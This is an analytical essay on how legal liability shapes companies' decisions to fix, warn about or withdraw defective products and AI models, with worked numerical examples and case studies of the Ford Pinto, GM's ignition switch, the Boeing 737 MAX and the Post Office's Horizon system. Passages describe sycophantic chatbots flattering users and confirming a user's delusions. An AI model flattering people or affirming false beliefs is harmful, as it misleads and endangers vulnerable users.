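A multiple m of 1/p, which here is 10, makes p × m × h equal h regardless of the gain. The company's expected liability is then $60 million a month, the full harm, and the company itself can compare that with b. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) use this reasoning in *Punitive Damages* to argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award more than compensation if and only if the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability.

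A court has little evidence for estimating p, because p depends on how many people never came forward. A company can also lower p, for example by not investigating.

If the multiple is too high, companies will withdraw some systems that are worth keeping. Suppose that b is $80 million instead of $20 million, with the same harm. Continued use is now right, because the system does $20 million more good than harm each month. With a multiple of 10, the company expects to pay $60 million, so it keeps the system running. With a multiple of 20, it expects to pay $120 million, so it withdraws the system.

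The same mistake can happen when users get more out of a system than they pay for. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, points out that a manufacturer ignores this extra value and so may recall a product too readily. If users in the original example got another $50 million of benefit a month on top of the company's $20 million, continued use would be right, because the $70 million total would exceed the $60 million cost. Such a calculation should include the benefit to the man who said GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. But a favourable total doesn't help the people the system harms, and a court may still have good reason to make the company pay them.

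Delaying payment makes damages cheaper for the company. If it pays five years after the harm and discounts future payments at 10% a year, a dollar of damages costs it 62 cents today (1 ÷ 1.1⁵). The expected liability falls from $6 million to about $3.7 million, and the multiple needed to change the decision rises from 3.3 to about 5.4. To make the company bear the full harm, the multiple would have to be about 16. Courts could cancel the effect of delay by adding interest at the same rate from the date of the harm.

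Even damages raised by the right multiple may not deter the people who decide whether to fix a defect. Polinsky and Shavell note that when a corporation pays punitive damages, its shareholders and customers often bear the cost, and the employees at fault are punished no more than before. A product manager with a target to meet this quarter may not care much about a judgment five years away.

The company usually has a third choice, which is to fix part of the problem. Suppose this partial fix costs $5 million a month, in engineering and lost usage, and prevents two-thirds of the harm. The table gives the company's expected result for each choice, in millions of dollars a month, with p still at 0.1 and no delay.

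| Choice | Company's gain | Harm to others | Result if m = 1 | Result if m = 4 | Result if m = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave as is | 20 | 60 | 14 | −4 | −40 |
| Fix in part | 15 | 20 | 13 | 7 | −5 |
| Withdraw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With exact compensation, the company leaves the defect alone, because a fix that spares other people $40 million would lose it $1 million a month. The fix becomes profitable once damages exceed 1.25 times exact compensation, but the company won't withdraw the system until they exceed 7.5 times. A modest increase in liability can therefore lead companies to make cheap repairs without forcing them to give up profitable products.

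### Rivals, limited assets and small harms

A company with competitors has more to lose from withdrawing a popular system. If losing users to a rival would raise b from $20 million to $30 million, the multiple needed for withdrawal rises from 3.3 to 5. Society may lose nothing when those users switch, since the rival gains what the company loses. If the rival's system has the same defect, much of the harm continues there, so one company's withdrawal achieves little unless the others also withdraw their systems.

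Competition can also make products safer. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) describes a model in which several firms invest in safety and customers can see how safe each product is. A firm that makes its product safer takes customers from its rivals, which is called business stealing. When the products are weak substitutes, this effect is small, and competition reduces investment in safety because each firm expects fewer sales over which to spread the cost. As the products become closer substitutes, business stealing outweighs the effect of lower sales, and investment rises again.

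Chatbots are fairly close substitutes, so companies would have reason to fix flaws that users noticed and disliked. But users often neither notice sycophancy nor dislike it. OpenAI's "Code Orange" came after the company had made its chatbot safer and found that users weren't warming to it. In a market like that, the firm with the more flattering model takes customers from its rivals.

A company also can't lose more than it has. Suppose the system in the example runs for a year, bringing in $240 million and doing $720 million of harm, and that courts award 10 times the harm in damages. If each victim separately has a one-in-ten chance of winning, the company will pay about $720 million, and a company that can afford this has good reason to stop. If the outcome instead depends on a single event, such as the leak of a memo, the company faces a 10% chance of a $7.2 billion judgment. A company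 worth $1 billion can lose only $1 billion, so its expected cost is $100 million, less than the $240 million the system brings in. The same is true for any company with less than $2.4 billion to lose. The largest providers are well above that level, but many deployers and start-ups aren't.

People are also less likely to sue when each of them loses only a little. If 600 people each lose $100,000, many of them will find a lawyer, but if the same $60 million loss is spread over 12 million people at $5 each, hardly anyone will sue. If p falls to 0.01 as a result, the expected liability is $600,000 a month. It would then take a multiple of 33 to change the decision and a multiple of 100 to make the company bear the full harm. A regulator or a class action, in which one lawsuit covers many people, can raise p by combining the claims. Neither helps much when people don't know they have lost anything,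 as with a chatbot whose advice leaves millions of users slightly worse off.

### Why heavier liability can delay a recall

Up to this point p has been the same whether or not the company withdraws the system. Ben-Shahar drops that assumption. When a manufacturer recalls a product, past users learn that it may have hurt them, and juries tend to treat the recall as a confession. His main example is Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in September 2004 after a study linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Only a trickle of people had sued before the withdrawal, and thousands did soon afterwards. The jump was even sharper with Baycol, a cholesterol drug that Bayer recalled in August 2001. Nobody had sued over it before the recall, though the label already carried a warning, and within a year there were close to 15,000 lawsuits. (Some of these may have been due to the stronger evidence against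 the drug, which came at about the same time.)

His argument is easiest to follow in the terms already used here. Let n be the number of months the system has been in use, and let r be the chance that a harm leads to payment once the company has withdrawn the system. If the company carries on for another month, it gains b and expects to pay p × m × h for each of n + 1 months. If it withdraws now, it gains nothing and expects to pay r × m × h for each of n months. Withdrawal is cheaper only if

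b < m × h × [p − n(r − p)].

Withdrawing the system adds n(r − p) to the company's liability for past harm. This shouldn't affect the decision, because that harm has already happened. But the term makes the right-hand side smaller, so the company keeps a system it would otherwise have withdrawn, and the effect grows with every month of use.

In Ben-Shahar's model, r is 1. After a recall, everyone who suffered that type of harm sues successfully, including people whose heart attacks had nothing to do with Vioxx. A milder assumption is enough for the example. Suppose the system has been running for six months, and withdrawal would raise the chance of payment from 0.1 to 0.3. By withdrawing, the company would save $6 million in future liability, but it would give up $20 million in gains and add $72 million to what it expects to pay for past harm, leaving it $86 million worse off. With a multiple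 of 10, it would be $680 million worse off. Because the bracket is negative, no multiple will make the company withdraw, and a larger one gives it more reason to keep the system running.

Ben-Shahar concludes that a multiple would only make the problem worse. Spier (2011), in *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, thinks a multiple could encourage recalls, particularly when victims have trouble linking their injuries to the product. The inequality partly reconciles these views. While the bracket is positive, about the first two weeks in the example, a high enough multiple leads to withdrawal. After that, it discourages withdrawal. Extra damages that apply only after a recall discourage recalls from the start.

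The result also depends on whether the company can avoid the flood of lawsuits by keeping quiet. Suppose its managers expect a journalist to expose the defect next month whatever they do. Waiting a month then brings in $20 million but adds $60 million of harm. At the higher 0.3 chance of payment, the company can expect to pay $18 million for that harm before any damages multiple is applied, so a multiple above about 1.1 makes it cheaper to withdraw the system at once. Heavy damages therefore speed up withdrawal by a company that expects exposure, but can slow it down for one that expects to keep the defect hidden.

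Ben-Shahar would reduce the liability that follows a recall. One existing tool is Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which keeps plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove negligence or a defect. If the rule kept r from rising above p, the bracket would shrink to p and the past would no longer affect the decision. He admits that the rule can't do so completely, because a recall still alerts people, who then look for other evidence. Even a perfect Rule 407 would leave the company in the example weighing $6 million against $20 million, so making it stop would still require a multiple.

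A provider that hosts a model on its own servers can withdraw it from everyone at once and replace it without calling the change a recall. If users don't learn that the old version may have harmed them, r stays close to p, and Ben-Shahar's reason for delay mostly disappears. The provider still has a reason not to explain the change. OpenAI's announcement that it was retiring GPT-4o gave usage figures and did not mention harm, which fits this prediction, though companies write bland announcements for many reasons. People had also filed more than a dozen lawsuits by then, so the company had less to gain by staying quiet.

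The problem gets worse when a model's weights have been released, because the provider can take down its own copy but others can keep running the copies they have downloaded. Suppose 80% of the use is on those copies. Withdrawal then prevents only $12 million of the $60 million in monthly harm and saves the provider $1.2 million in expected liability, while the announcement still alerts everyone the model has hurt. If the provider's gain is still $20 million, withdrawal isn't worthwhile for society either. Hand's formula should therefore be applied before the weights are released, when the developer can still prevent all of the harm.

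### Buying products back or warning their owners

Spier writes about products already in people's homes. In 2000 the retailer Williams-Sonoma learned that it had sold nearly 1,000 gas grills that might catch fire or explode. It traced the buyers through credit card records, offered each the $200 purchase price plus a $50 gift certificate, and got back all but two of the grills.

Spier's model explains why manufacturers don't do this more often. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company learns each heater it has sold will cause $60 of harm on average, and that owners value keeping their heaters at anything from $20 to $120, spread evenly over that range. Ideally, the 40% of owners who value their heater at less than $60 would stop using it. Under strict liability they have no reason to, because the company will compensate them for any injury, so the company has to pay them to give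 up their heaters. If it offers $60, it gets 40% of the heaters back but saves nothing on them. If it offers $40, it gets back only 20% but saves $20 on each, and no other offer would save it more in total. Half the owners who ought to stop therefore keep using their heaters.

The company may not make an offer. Averaged over all owners, a buyback saves it $4 per heater, while society would gain $8 per heater if everyone who ought to stop using theirs did so. If contacting each owner costs $6, the company loses money on a buyback that would still be worthwhile for society. Spier proves in general that strictly liable manufacturers buy products back too rarely and offer too little when they do.

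A post-sale duty to warn, which requires a seller to tell users of dangers it learns of after the sale, works better than strict liability in Spier's model. The company is liable only if it failed to give a warning that was worth its cost. Warned owners bear their own losses, so those who value the heater at less than $60 stop using it. The company gives the warning because that is cheaper than paying for the harm. To apply the rule accurately, a court would need to know how dangerous the product was, how much owners valued it and what it cost to reach them, which Spier calls "heroic assumptions". Daughety and Reinganum add legal costs to a simpler version of the model. The duty to warn still works better than strict liability, which can be worse than no liability if lawsuits are expensive enough.

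Under a duty to warn, a company can escape liability by issuing a warning, so it has less reason to make a safe product in the first place. In Spier's main model this doesn't matter, because customers can see how much the company has invested in safety and pay accordingly. She acknowledges that if they can't, the duty provides weak incentives at best and strict liability may work better. This is a serious weakness for AI, because few people who use a chatbot can judge how well the provider tested it.

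The provider of a hosted model has nothing to buy back. It can switch the model off without anyone's consent, so low offers are no longer a problem. But it can also more easily make the opposite mistake and cut off people for whom the model is worth more than the risk, as many GPT-4o users felt OpenAI had done in August 2025. A warning at login would cost very little and leave the choice to users.

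But a warning protects only people who see it and can act on it. Someone whose delusions a chatbot has been confirming is poorly placed to judge a notice about sycophancy, and the patients of a clinic that uses the model may never see the notice. The provider of a hosted model, unlike the maker of a heater, can usually repair it remotely, a possibility Spier leaves for later work. If a warning alone ended its liability, the provider in the running example could post a notice, ignore the $6 million and keep collecting most of its $20 million. For hosted models, the duty would have to include repairing or withdrawing the model when that is worth the cost.

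Buybacks make no sense for released weights, because someone who takes money to delete one copy can keep another. Warnings are possible but hard to deliver. Under the Restatement, a seller has a post-sale duty to warn only if it can identify the people at risk and get an effective warning to them. A provider can post a notice on the download page and write to developers it knows about, but it has no way to reach the users of whatever those developers built. It can also publish corrected weights, but these will help only if developers switch to them. Even recalls of physical products can get a poor response. BernzOMatic recalled a gas heater in 1987, after carbon monoxide from the heaters had killed almost 40 people, and offered $250 for a product that had sold for $35. By one estimate, more than 7,000 of the 40,000 heaters stayed in use.

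## What earlier cases of known defects show: cars, aircraft and accounting software

Companies rarely let outsiders see how they weighed gains against harms, but in four cases courts, investigators and legislators obtained enough internal documents and testimony to reconstruct much of the decision. The products were a car whose fuel tank could rupture, a car whose engine and airbags could cut out, an airliner that could force its own nose down, and an accounting system that could show losses that had not occurred. These cases are famous because they ended badly, so they don't show how often a company leaves a documented fault alone and nobody gets hurt.

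### The Ford Pinto

Ford began designing the Pinto in 1968, aiming for a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The schedule was rushed, and the stylists decided where the fuel tank would go before the engineers had done their usual studies. The tank sat behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a crash. When Ford drove a finished Pinto into a barrier at 21 miles per hour, a bolt head on the axle housing punctured the tank.

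These facts come from a California appeals court's opinion, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (Tamura, 1981). The court found that the test results had gone up the chain of command to the executives who approved production. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that they knew the tank could rupture at low speeds and went ahead to save money. (The court had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the plaintiffs, who had won at trial, so this is the case against Ford at its strongest.)

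The fixes for the Pinto's fuel tank were cheap. A shield between the axle housing and the tank would have cost $2.35 a car, and a nylon bladder inside the tank $5.25 to $8. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have made the tank safe in a rear-end collision with a full-sized car going 34 to 38 miles per hour. In May 1972, a Ford Galaxie going between 28 and 37 miles per hour hit a Pinto that had stalled on a California freeway. The Pinto's driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, was permanently disfigured.

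Ford kept selling the car unchanged partly because no federal rule yet required anything better. In April 1971 its managers discussed a report on a proposed fuel-system standard. In the report, Ford engineers recommended waiting until 1976 to add a bladder or similar protection to the affected models. The delay would save $20.9 million.

A different document became famous. In 1973 two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby, compared the costs and benefits of preventing fuel leaks:

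| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The magazine Mother Jones publicised the memo in 1977, and many people came to believe that Ford had calculated it would be cheaper to let Pinto drivers burn. The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected this in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The memo covered cars and light trucks across the American industry, and it dealt with leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Ford had prepared it for the federal safety regulator, which was considering a rollover standard. The $200,000 was the regulator's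 value for a life, not an estimate of what Ford would pay in court. The jury in the Grimshaw case never saw the memo because the judge excluded it. The jurors did see the 1971 report on deferring the fixes, which also covered more models than the Pinto.

Schwartz also thought the death toll was probably much closer to the 27 the regulator had counted than to the hundreds Mother Jones had estimated. He accepted that the Pinto did worse than the average car in fires after rear-end crashes. Nearly twenty years later, a writer at the trade publication WardsAuto repeated the older story in an article on Toyota, and a Ford manager contacted the writer to correct it.

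The correction clears Ford of having written that particular calculation about the Pinto, but not of putting off cheap fixes, and it doesn't settle whether the fixes would have passed Hand's test. Ford eventually recalled about 1.5 million cars, so the $15.30 package would have cost about $23 million. At $200,000 each, 27 deaths come to $5.4 million. But the US Department of Transportation now values a life at more than $13 million, or nearly $2 million in 1972 money, which brings the total to about $50 million. This comparison is rough because it leaves out injuries and later deaths and assumes the package would have saved everyone. Whether Ford was careless by Hand's formula therefore depends largely on the value assigned to a life.

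The evidence came out through the lawsuit. Copp was the plaintiffs' main witness on the tank, and the judge let them keep his name from Ford's lawyers until he was due to testify. The jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, but the trial judge cut the latter to $3.5 million. With the $560,000 for Gray's family, Ford owed about $6.6 million, less than a third of what its engineers had expected to save by waiting. Ford also had to pay for other lawsuits and the 1978 recall.

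Indiana then prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three young women died in a burning Pinto. The company faced a fine of at most $30,000. Ford got the trial moved some fifty miles to a small town, as the law professor Richard Epstein recounted in 1980. The jury acquitted the company, and none of the executives who had approved the car paid anything.

### The General Motors ignition switch

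The people who approved the car at Ford had seen the test results, whereas knowledge of the defect at General Motors was scattered among engineers, lawyers and committees for over a decade.

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars turned too easily. A knee or a heavy key ring could knock it out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and the power steering and disabled the airbags. In 2002 the engineer responsible, Ray DeGiorgio, approved the switch although it fell short of GM's specification. He had so much trouble with it that he called it the "switch from hell" (MPR News, *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes*, 2014).

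GM's board later hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed over 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*. By 2004 GM's engineers knew that the cars could stall on the road, but they classed this as a customer convenience issue because they didn't realise that a stalled car would also lose its airbags. Valukas concluded that the label did lasting damage, because it let engineers reject a fix over its cost, which would hardly have counted for a safety defect.

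In November 2004 engineers took possible solutions to two committees, but neither acted. One should have been well placed to catch the mistake. GM had put engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle on that committee so that they could recognise when a problem in one part affected another, according to Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014).

More committees followed, and Valukas found it impossible to identify an actual decision-maker. He wrote, "Although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility." GM employees had names for avoiding responsibility. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* describes the "GM salute", in which people cross their arms and point at others. The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes the "GM nod",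 in which everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan, then leaves the room and does nothing.

In 2005 emails that Congress released in 2014, GM staff estimated that a better ignition switch would cost about 90 cents a car, plus $400,000 for tooling. They expected it to save only 10 to 15 cents a car in warranty claims, so they saw no business case for it. Putting the better switch in all of the roughly 2.6 million cars GM eventually recalled would have cost less than $3 million. Instead, GM sent dealers a bulletin advising drivers to take heavy items off their key rings. It sold over 200,000 of the cars in each of the next two years.

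The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, disputed that GM's people had simply misunderstood stalling. It pointed out that in May 2004, after a long fight with the regulator, GM's senior recall committees had decided that stalling alone was reason enough to recall some Oldsmobile and GMC vehicles. Valukas had left this out. Insurance Journal's *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch* (2014) noted that he was also chairman of a law firm that GM used as outside counsel. His account of confusion is well documented, but the Oldsmobile recall makes it harder to believe that nobody senior could have known stalling was grounds for a recall.

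In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch without changing its part number. GM's investigators later noticed that the problem became less common in newer cars but could not work out why. They never compared an old switch with a new one, but an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer eventually did, according to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*. Meanwhile, GM's lawyers had failed to act on warnings that a jury might award punitive damages. Economists expect a company to respond to such warnings, but these stayed in the legal department, and Valukas found that top executives knew few details.

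GM began the recall in February 2014. Fortune's *GM fires 15 workers following internal recall probe* (2014) reports that it dismissed 15 employees that June. In September 2015 it forfeited $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend a criminal charge while the company meets certain conditions. The Justice Department's *Manhattan US Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* states that GM admitted hiding the defect from the regulator and misleading customers, and that it accepted an independent monitor. The admission covered only the period from spring 2012 to early 2014, when knowledge was easiest to prove. Prosecutors charged no employee. GM also set aside $575 million for most of the civil lawsuits.

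The number of deaths attributed to GM's ignition switches depends on the standard of proof. GM acknowledged 15. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) gives 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries. Associated Press' *GM Reaches Deal With Feds Over Ignition Switch Issue* refers to at least 169 deaths linked to the switches.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a false reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and 189 people died. On 10 March 2019, much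 the same happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and another 157 people died.

In September 2020, staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published a report on what Boeing had known about MCAS. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS went wrong in a simulator, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing still used the usual assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether a single faulty sensor could mislead the system. In 2016 Boeing increased how far each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser on the tail, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

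In November 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, discovered in a simulator that MCAS now operated at low speeds. He messaged a colleague that it was "running rampant" and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He had earlier persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Prosecutors said he then kept the change from the agency. His lawyers said the messages were about a faulty simulator, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

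Boeing has never published a price for making MCAS safer. It eventually fixed the system mostly with new software that compares both sensors and limits how often MCAS can act. Training was the bigger cost. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator sessions for pilots who already flew the older 737. With hundreds of aircraft on order, anything that drew regulators' attention to MCAS could be expensive.

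Boeing also put off repairing a fault it knew about. In August 2017 it learned that an alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. It scheduled the repair for a software update in 2020 and did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash. Boeing maintained that pilots didn't need the alert to fly safely.

The FAA might have caught the problem with MCAS, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. Under this arrangement, which is common in aviation, some of a manufacturer's own employees check for the FAA that a design meets the rules, because the agency has far too few engineers to do all of that itself. But these employees depend on the manufacturer for their salaries and careers. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure. The House investigators also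 found cases in which such employees knew of a problem and did not tell the FAA.

After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every three years. The agency had already reminded pilots how to respond to a runaway stabiliser, and it let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software, apparently assuming there was time to finish before another crash. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

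Crash investigators, journalists and congressional staff uncovered most of this. Boeing had given prosecutors Forkner's messages in February 2019, before the second crash, but the FAA and the public did not see them until October.

In January 2021 Boeing reached a settlement with the Justice Department, which valued it at $2.5 billion. Only $243.6 million of this was a criminal penalty. Another $500 million went to a fund for the victims' families, and $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, much of which Boeing had already promised. Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and after a failed plea deal they agreed to drop the case in exchange for further payments. A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. The 20-month grounding cost Boeing far more than the penalty did, about $20 billion by common estimates.

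Boeing's board dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. He left with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million and later paid $1 million to settle a regulator's claim that he had misled investors. When shareholders sued the directors for neglecting safety, the directors' insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

The UK Post Office began installing the Horizon accounting system in its branches in 1999. ICL Pathway, later part of Fujitsu, had built it. In today's terms, Fujitsu was the provider and the Post Office was the deployer, which used the system on the subpostmasters who ran most branches. Their contracts made them liable for shortfalls, so if Horizon showed a false shortfall, they could have to pay it.

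The developers of the Post Office's Horizon software knew early that the part handling sales and cash was poor. In 1998 an internal task force concluded that whoever had written it had "no understanding of elementary mathematics", according to Computer Weekly's *Team working on controversial Post Office Horizon EPOSS software*. An internal audit the next year found that part still unstable and recommended that managers reconsider rewriting it.

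In May 2000 a manager, Mike Coombs, closed the recommendation with the words "Effectively as a management team we have accepted the ongoing cost of maintenance". An auditor had been asking since December for figures on how many repairs the live system needed. By then ICL Pathway was installing Horizon in more than 300 branches a week.

Terence Austin, who led the system's development, defended the decision at a hearing recorded in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *27 October 2022* (2022). He said that about 80% of the problems came from error handling and printing, so his team repaired those parts. He also said that rewriting everything would have been very risky, that none of the senior engineers he trusted had favoured it, and that the number of open faults had fallen to the level in the contract. This is a reasonable engineering argument, since new code would have brought new bugs.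 But a separate fault that put branch accounts out of balance remained. In a February 2000 report, one of Austin's colleagues described a letter to the Post Office as an attempt to avoid the conclusion that ICL Pathway had missed such errors or failed to report them. Austin told the inquiry that the company had reported everything.

Nobody has published what a rewrite would have cost. A Fujitsu developer recalled that about a decade later it would still have been "too expensive to do a thorough job" on the error handling, because the team was busy moving to a new version, according to Information Age's *Fujitsu helped convict PO managers over buggy software*. Around 2013 the Post Office planned to replace Fujitsu with IBM and other suppliers, then dropped the idea. A former executive told the inquiry he understood that this was because of cost and doubts about delivery, Computer Weekly reported.

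Cost explains why the faults stayed in the software, but not why the Post Office took people to court over them. Between 2000 and 2013 it prosecuted subpostmasters for theft, fraud and false accounting, using Horizon's figures as proof that money was missing. In closing submissions to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), its lawyers conceded that a mindset had taken hold in which Horizon had no bugs and any shortfall was due to mistakes or dishonesty. Admitting a fault would also have cast doubt on every earlier conviction, so each prosecution made it harder to admit one.

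The law made the prosecutions easier. Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office was among those that wanted this rule repealed, and Parliament repealed it with effect from 2000. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Subpostmasters could in theory produce such evidence, but Fujitsu held it in a database of known errors. *The Horizon Scandal as Socio-Technical Failure* (2026) cites research showing that the defence of Seema Misra, who was jailed in 2010 while pregnant, tried four times to get disclosure and failed.

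Subpostmasters complained almost from the start, but each had seen only one branch. In 2009 they formed a campaign group, and 555 of them eventually sued together. In December 2019 a High Court judge held that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". It also emerged that a lawyer advising the Post Office had warned in 2013 that a Fujitsu engineer who gave expert evidence had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of.

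In the *Introduction* (2025) to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report, the chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show false losses. He found that various Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known it too. According to Bloomberg (2024), Fujitsu has said it did not at first realise how the Post Office was using its bug reports, but its European head admitted that it later did.

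That first volume mainly covers the victims and their compensation, so the chair's findings on individual decisions are still to come. In July 2026 Williams wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the other five volumes were some months away and would appear together. They were still unpublished in mid-November.

About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. The first group settlement, in 2019, was for about £58 million, most of which went on legal costs. Victims had received over £1.2 billion by around October 2025, according to the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, and most of that is public money. Fujitsu's share is undecided. A minister told Parliament in October 2025 that talks with the company would probably have to wait for the rest of the inquiry's findings (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The police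 are also waiting for those findings before they recommend charges, according to the journalist Nick Wallis in Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026).

### Patterns in the four cases

| Case | Early record of the fault | Recall, grounding or judgment | Years between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pinto | 1970 | 1978 | 8 |
| GM switch | 2002 | 2014 | 12 |
| 737 MAX | 2012 | 2019 | 7 |
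| Horizon | 1998 | 2019 | 21 |

At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar of damages costs a company only 32 cents after a delay of 12 years, as at GM, and about 14 cents after 21 years, as with Horizon. By the time a company pays, the managers who made the decision have usually left those jobs. Shareholders, insurers and taxpayers paid nearly all the costs in these cases, and most of the people who lost their jobs at GM had not set its budgets.

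Knowledge of a defect was often split within these cases, but not always. This describes GM best, and to some extent Boeing and the Post Office, where the people who understood a fault were often not the people relying on the product. At Ford, the crash test results reached top executives. Better internal reporting would therefore have helped GM more than Ford, whose executives already had the results but needed a reason to act on them.

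The fixes also varied in cost. Ford and GM turned down parts that cost a few dollars or less. Boeing could afford its software change, but the change might have required retraining, which threatened a sales promise. ICL Pathway faced a costly rewrite that could have failed. The Post Office could have stopped treating the software's figures as proof at little cost, and a company that deploys a faulty AI system can often rely on it less too.

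### What differs for AI

GM had to bring millions of cars back to dealers, and Boeing had to wait for regulators to approve even its new software. A company that hosts a model faces neither obstacle, so the expense of a recall is a weak excuse for leaving the model as it is.

Easy updates can also destroy evidence. GM's investigators lost years because DeGiorgio had changed the switch without changing the part number. Fujitsu's engineers could alter branch accounts remotely, and the system did not reliably log what they did. If an AI provider changes a model but keeps its name, someone hurt in March may be unable to reproduce the model's behavior in June. An injured person needs to know which version was running and needs the provider to have kept a copy.

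Chatbot providers often have logs of what users typed and what the model answered. GM had to wait for crash reports, but a provider can search its logs for problems, as OpenAI did when it estimated how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania. This makes it harder for a provider to claim it didn't know about a defect. But the logs help victims only if the company searches them, keeps the results and hands them over. The subpostmasters spent years trying to see an existing error database.

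Proving the cause will often be harder than it was with cars or aircraft. Investigators can examine a punctured fuel tank, and a flight recorder shows what the controls did, but a chatbot's effect on a person in distress is hard to separate from everything else in that person's life. In the invented example used earlier, an update doubles signs of psychosis or mania from 7 users in 10,000 to 14, so half of the 14 cases would have happened anyway. A plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm. On these figures alone, each of the 14 has only an even chance of being one of the extra cases, so all 14 could lose even though the update harmed seven of them.

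Horizon is the closest precedent for cases where an AI system's output is used as evidence against someone. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked whether courts should still presume that a computer was working properly. That presumption was still in force after the consultation, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, argue that it suits AI systems badly. One difficulty is that a language model can work exactly as its developers expect and still give a false answer one time in twenty, so presuming that it worked properly doesn't help a court decide whether a particular answer was false.

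## How liability can discourage companies from studying or recording flaws

In all four cases, investigators and plaintiffs worked largely from the companies' own records, such as Ford's crash tests and Fujitsu's database of known errors. A company that keeps fewer records leaves them less evidence. Rules that punish companies for what they knew, or make them publish it, can therefore lead companies to find out less.

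### Testing when a company must publish the result

Polinsky and Shavell model this problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010). They start with firms that are not liable for the harm their products do, so that only the disclosure rule matters. Each firm sells a different product and does not know at first how harmful it is. The firm can find out by paying for tests, which cost some firms more than others. Buyers know how much harm such products do on average, but not how much any one product does or whether its maker has tested it. They buy a product if it is worth more to them than its price plus the harm they expect from it.

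Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests its product must publish the result. (The model assumes the state can find out who has tested, since it can compel testimony.) If a firm publishes nothing, buyers conclude it hasn't tested and expect average harm.

When disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes a good result and withholds a bad one. Buyers understand this, so they expect a silent firm's product to be worse than average. But some silent firms haven't tested, and a firm with a bad result can hide among them.

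Testing is worth more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory, because the firm can hide a bad result. A firm that doesn't test also loses sales, because buyers suspect it of hiding one. So more firms test and buyers learn of more good results, but firms never disclose the bad ones.

Polinsky and Shavell give two numerical examples, scaled up here into dollars. Nine in ten buyers value the product at $50, and the rest value it at $70. The product costs nothing to make and causes each user either $40 or $60 of harm. Testing costs $2 per potential buyer for half the firms and $10 for the other half.

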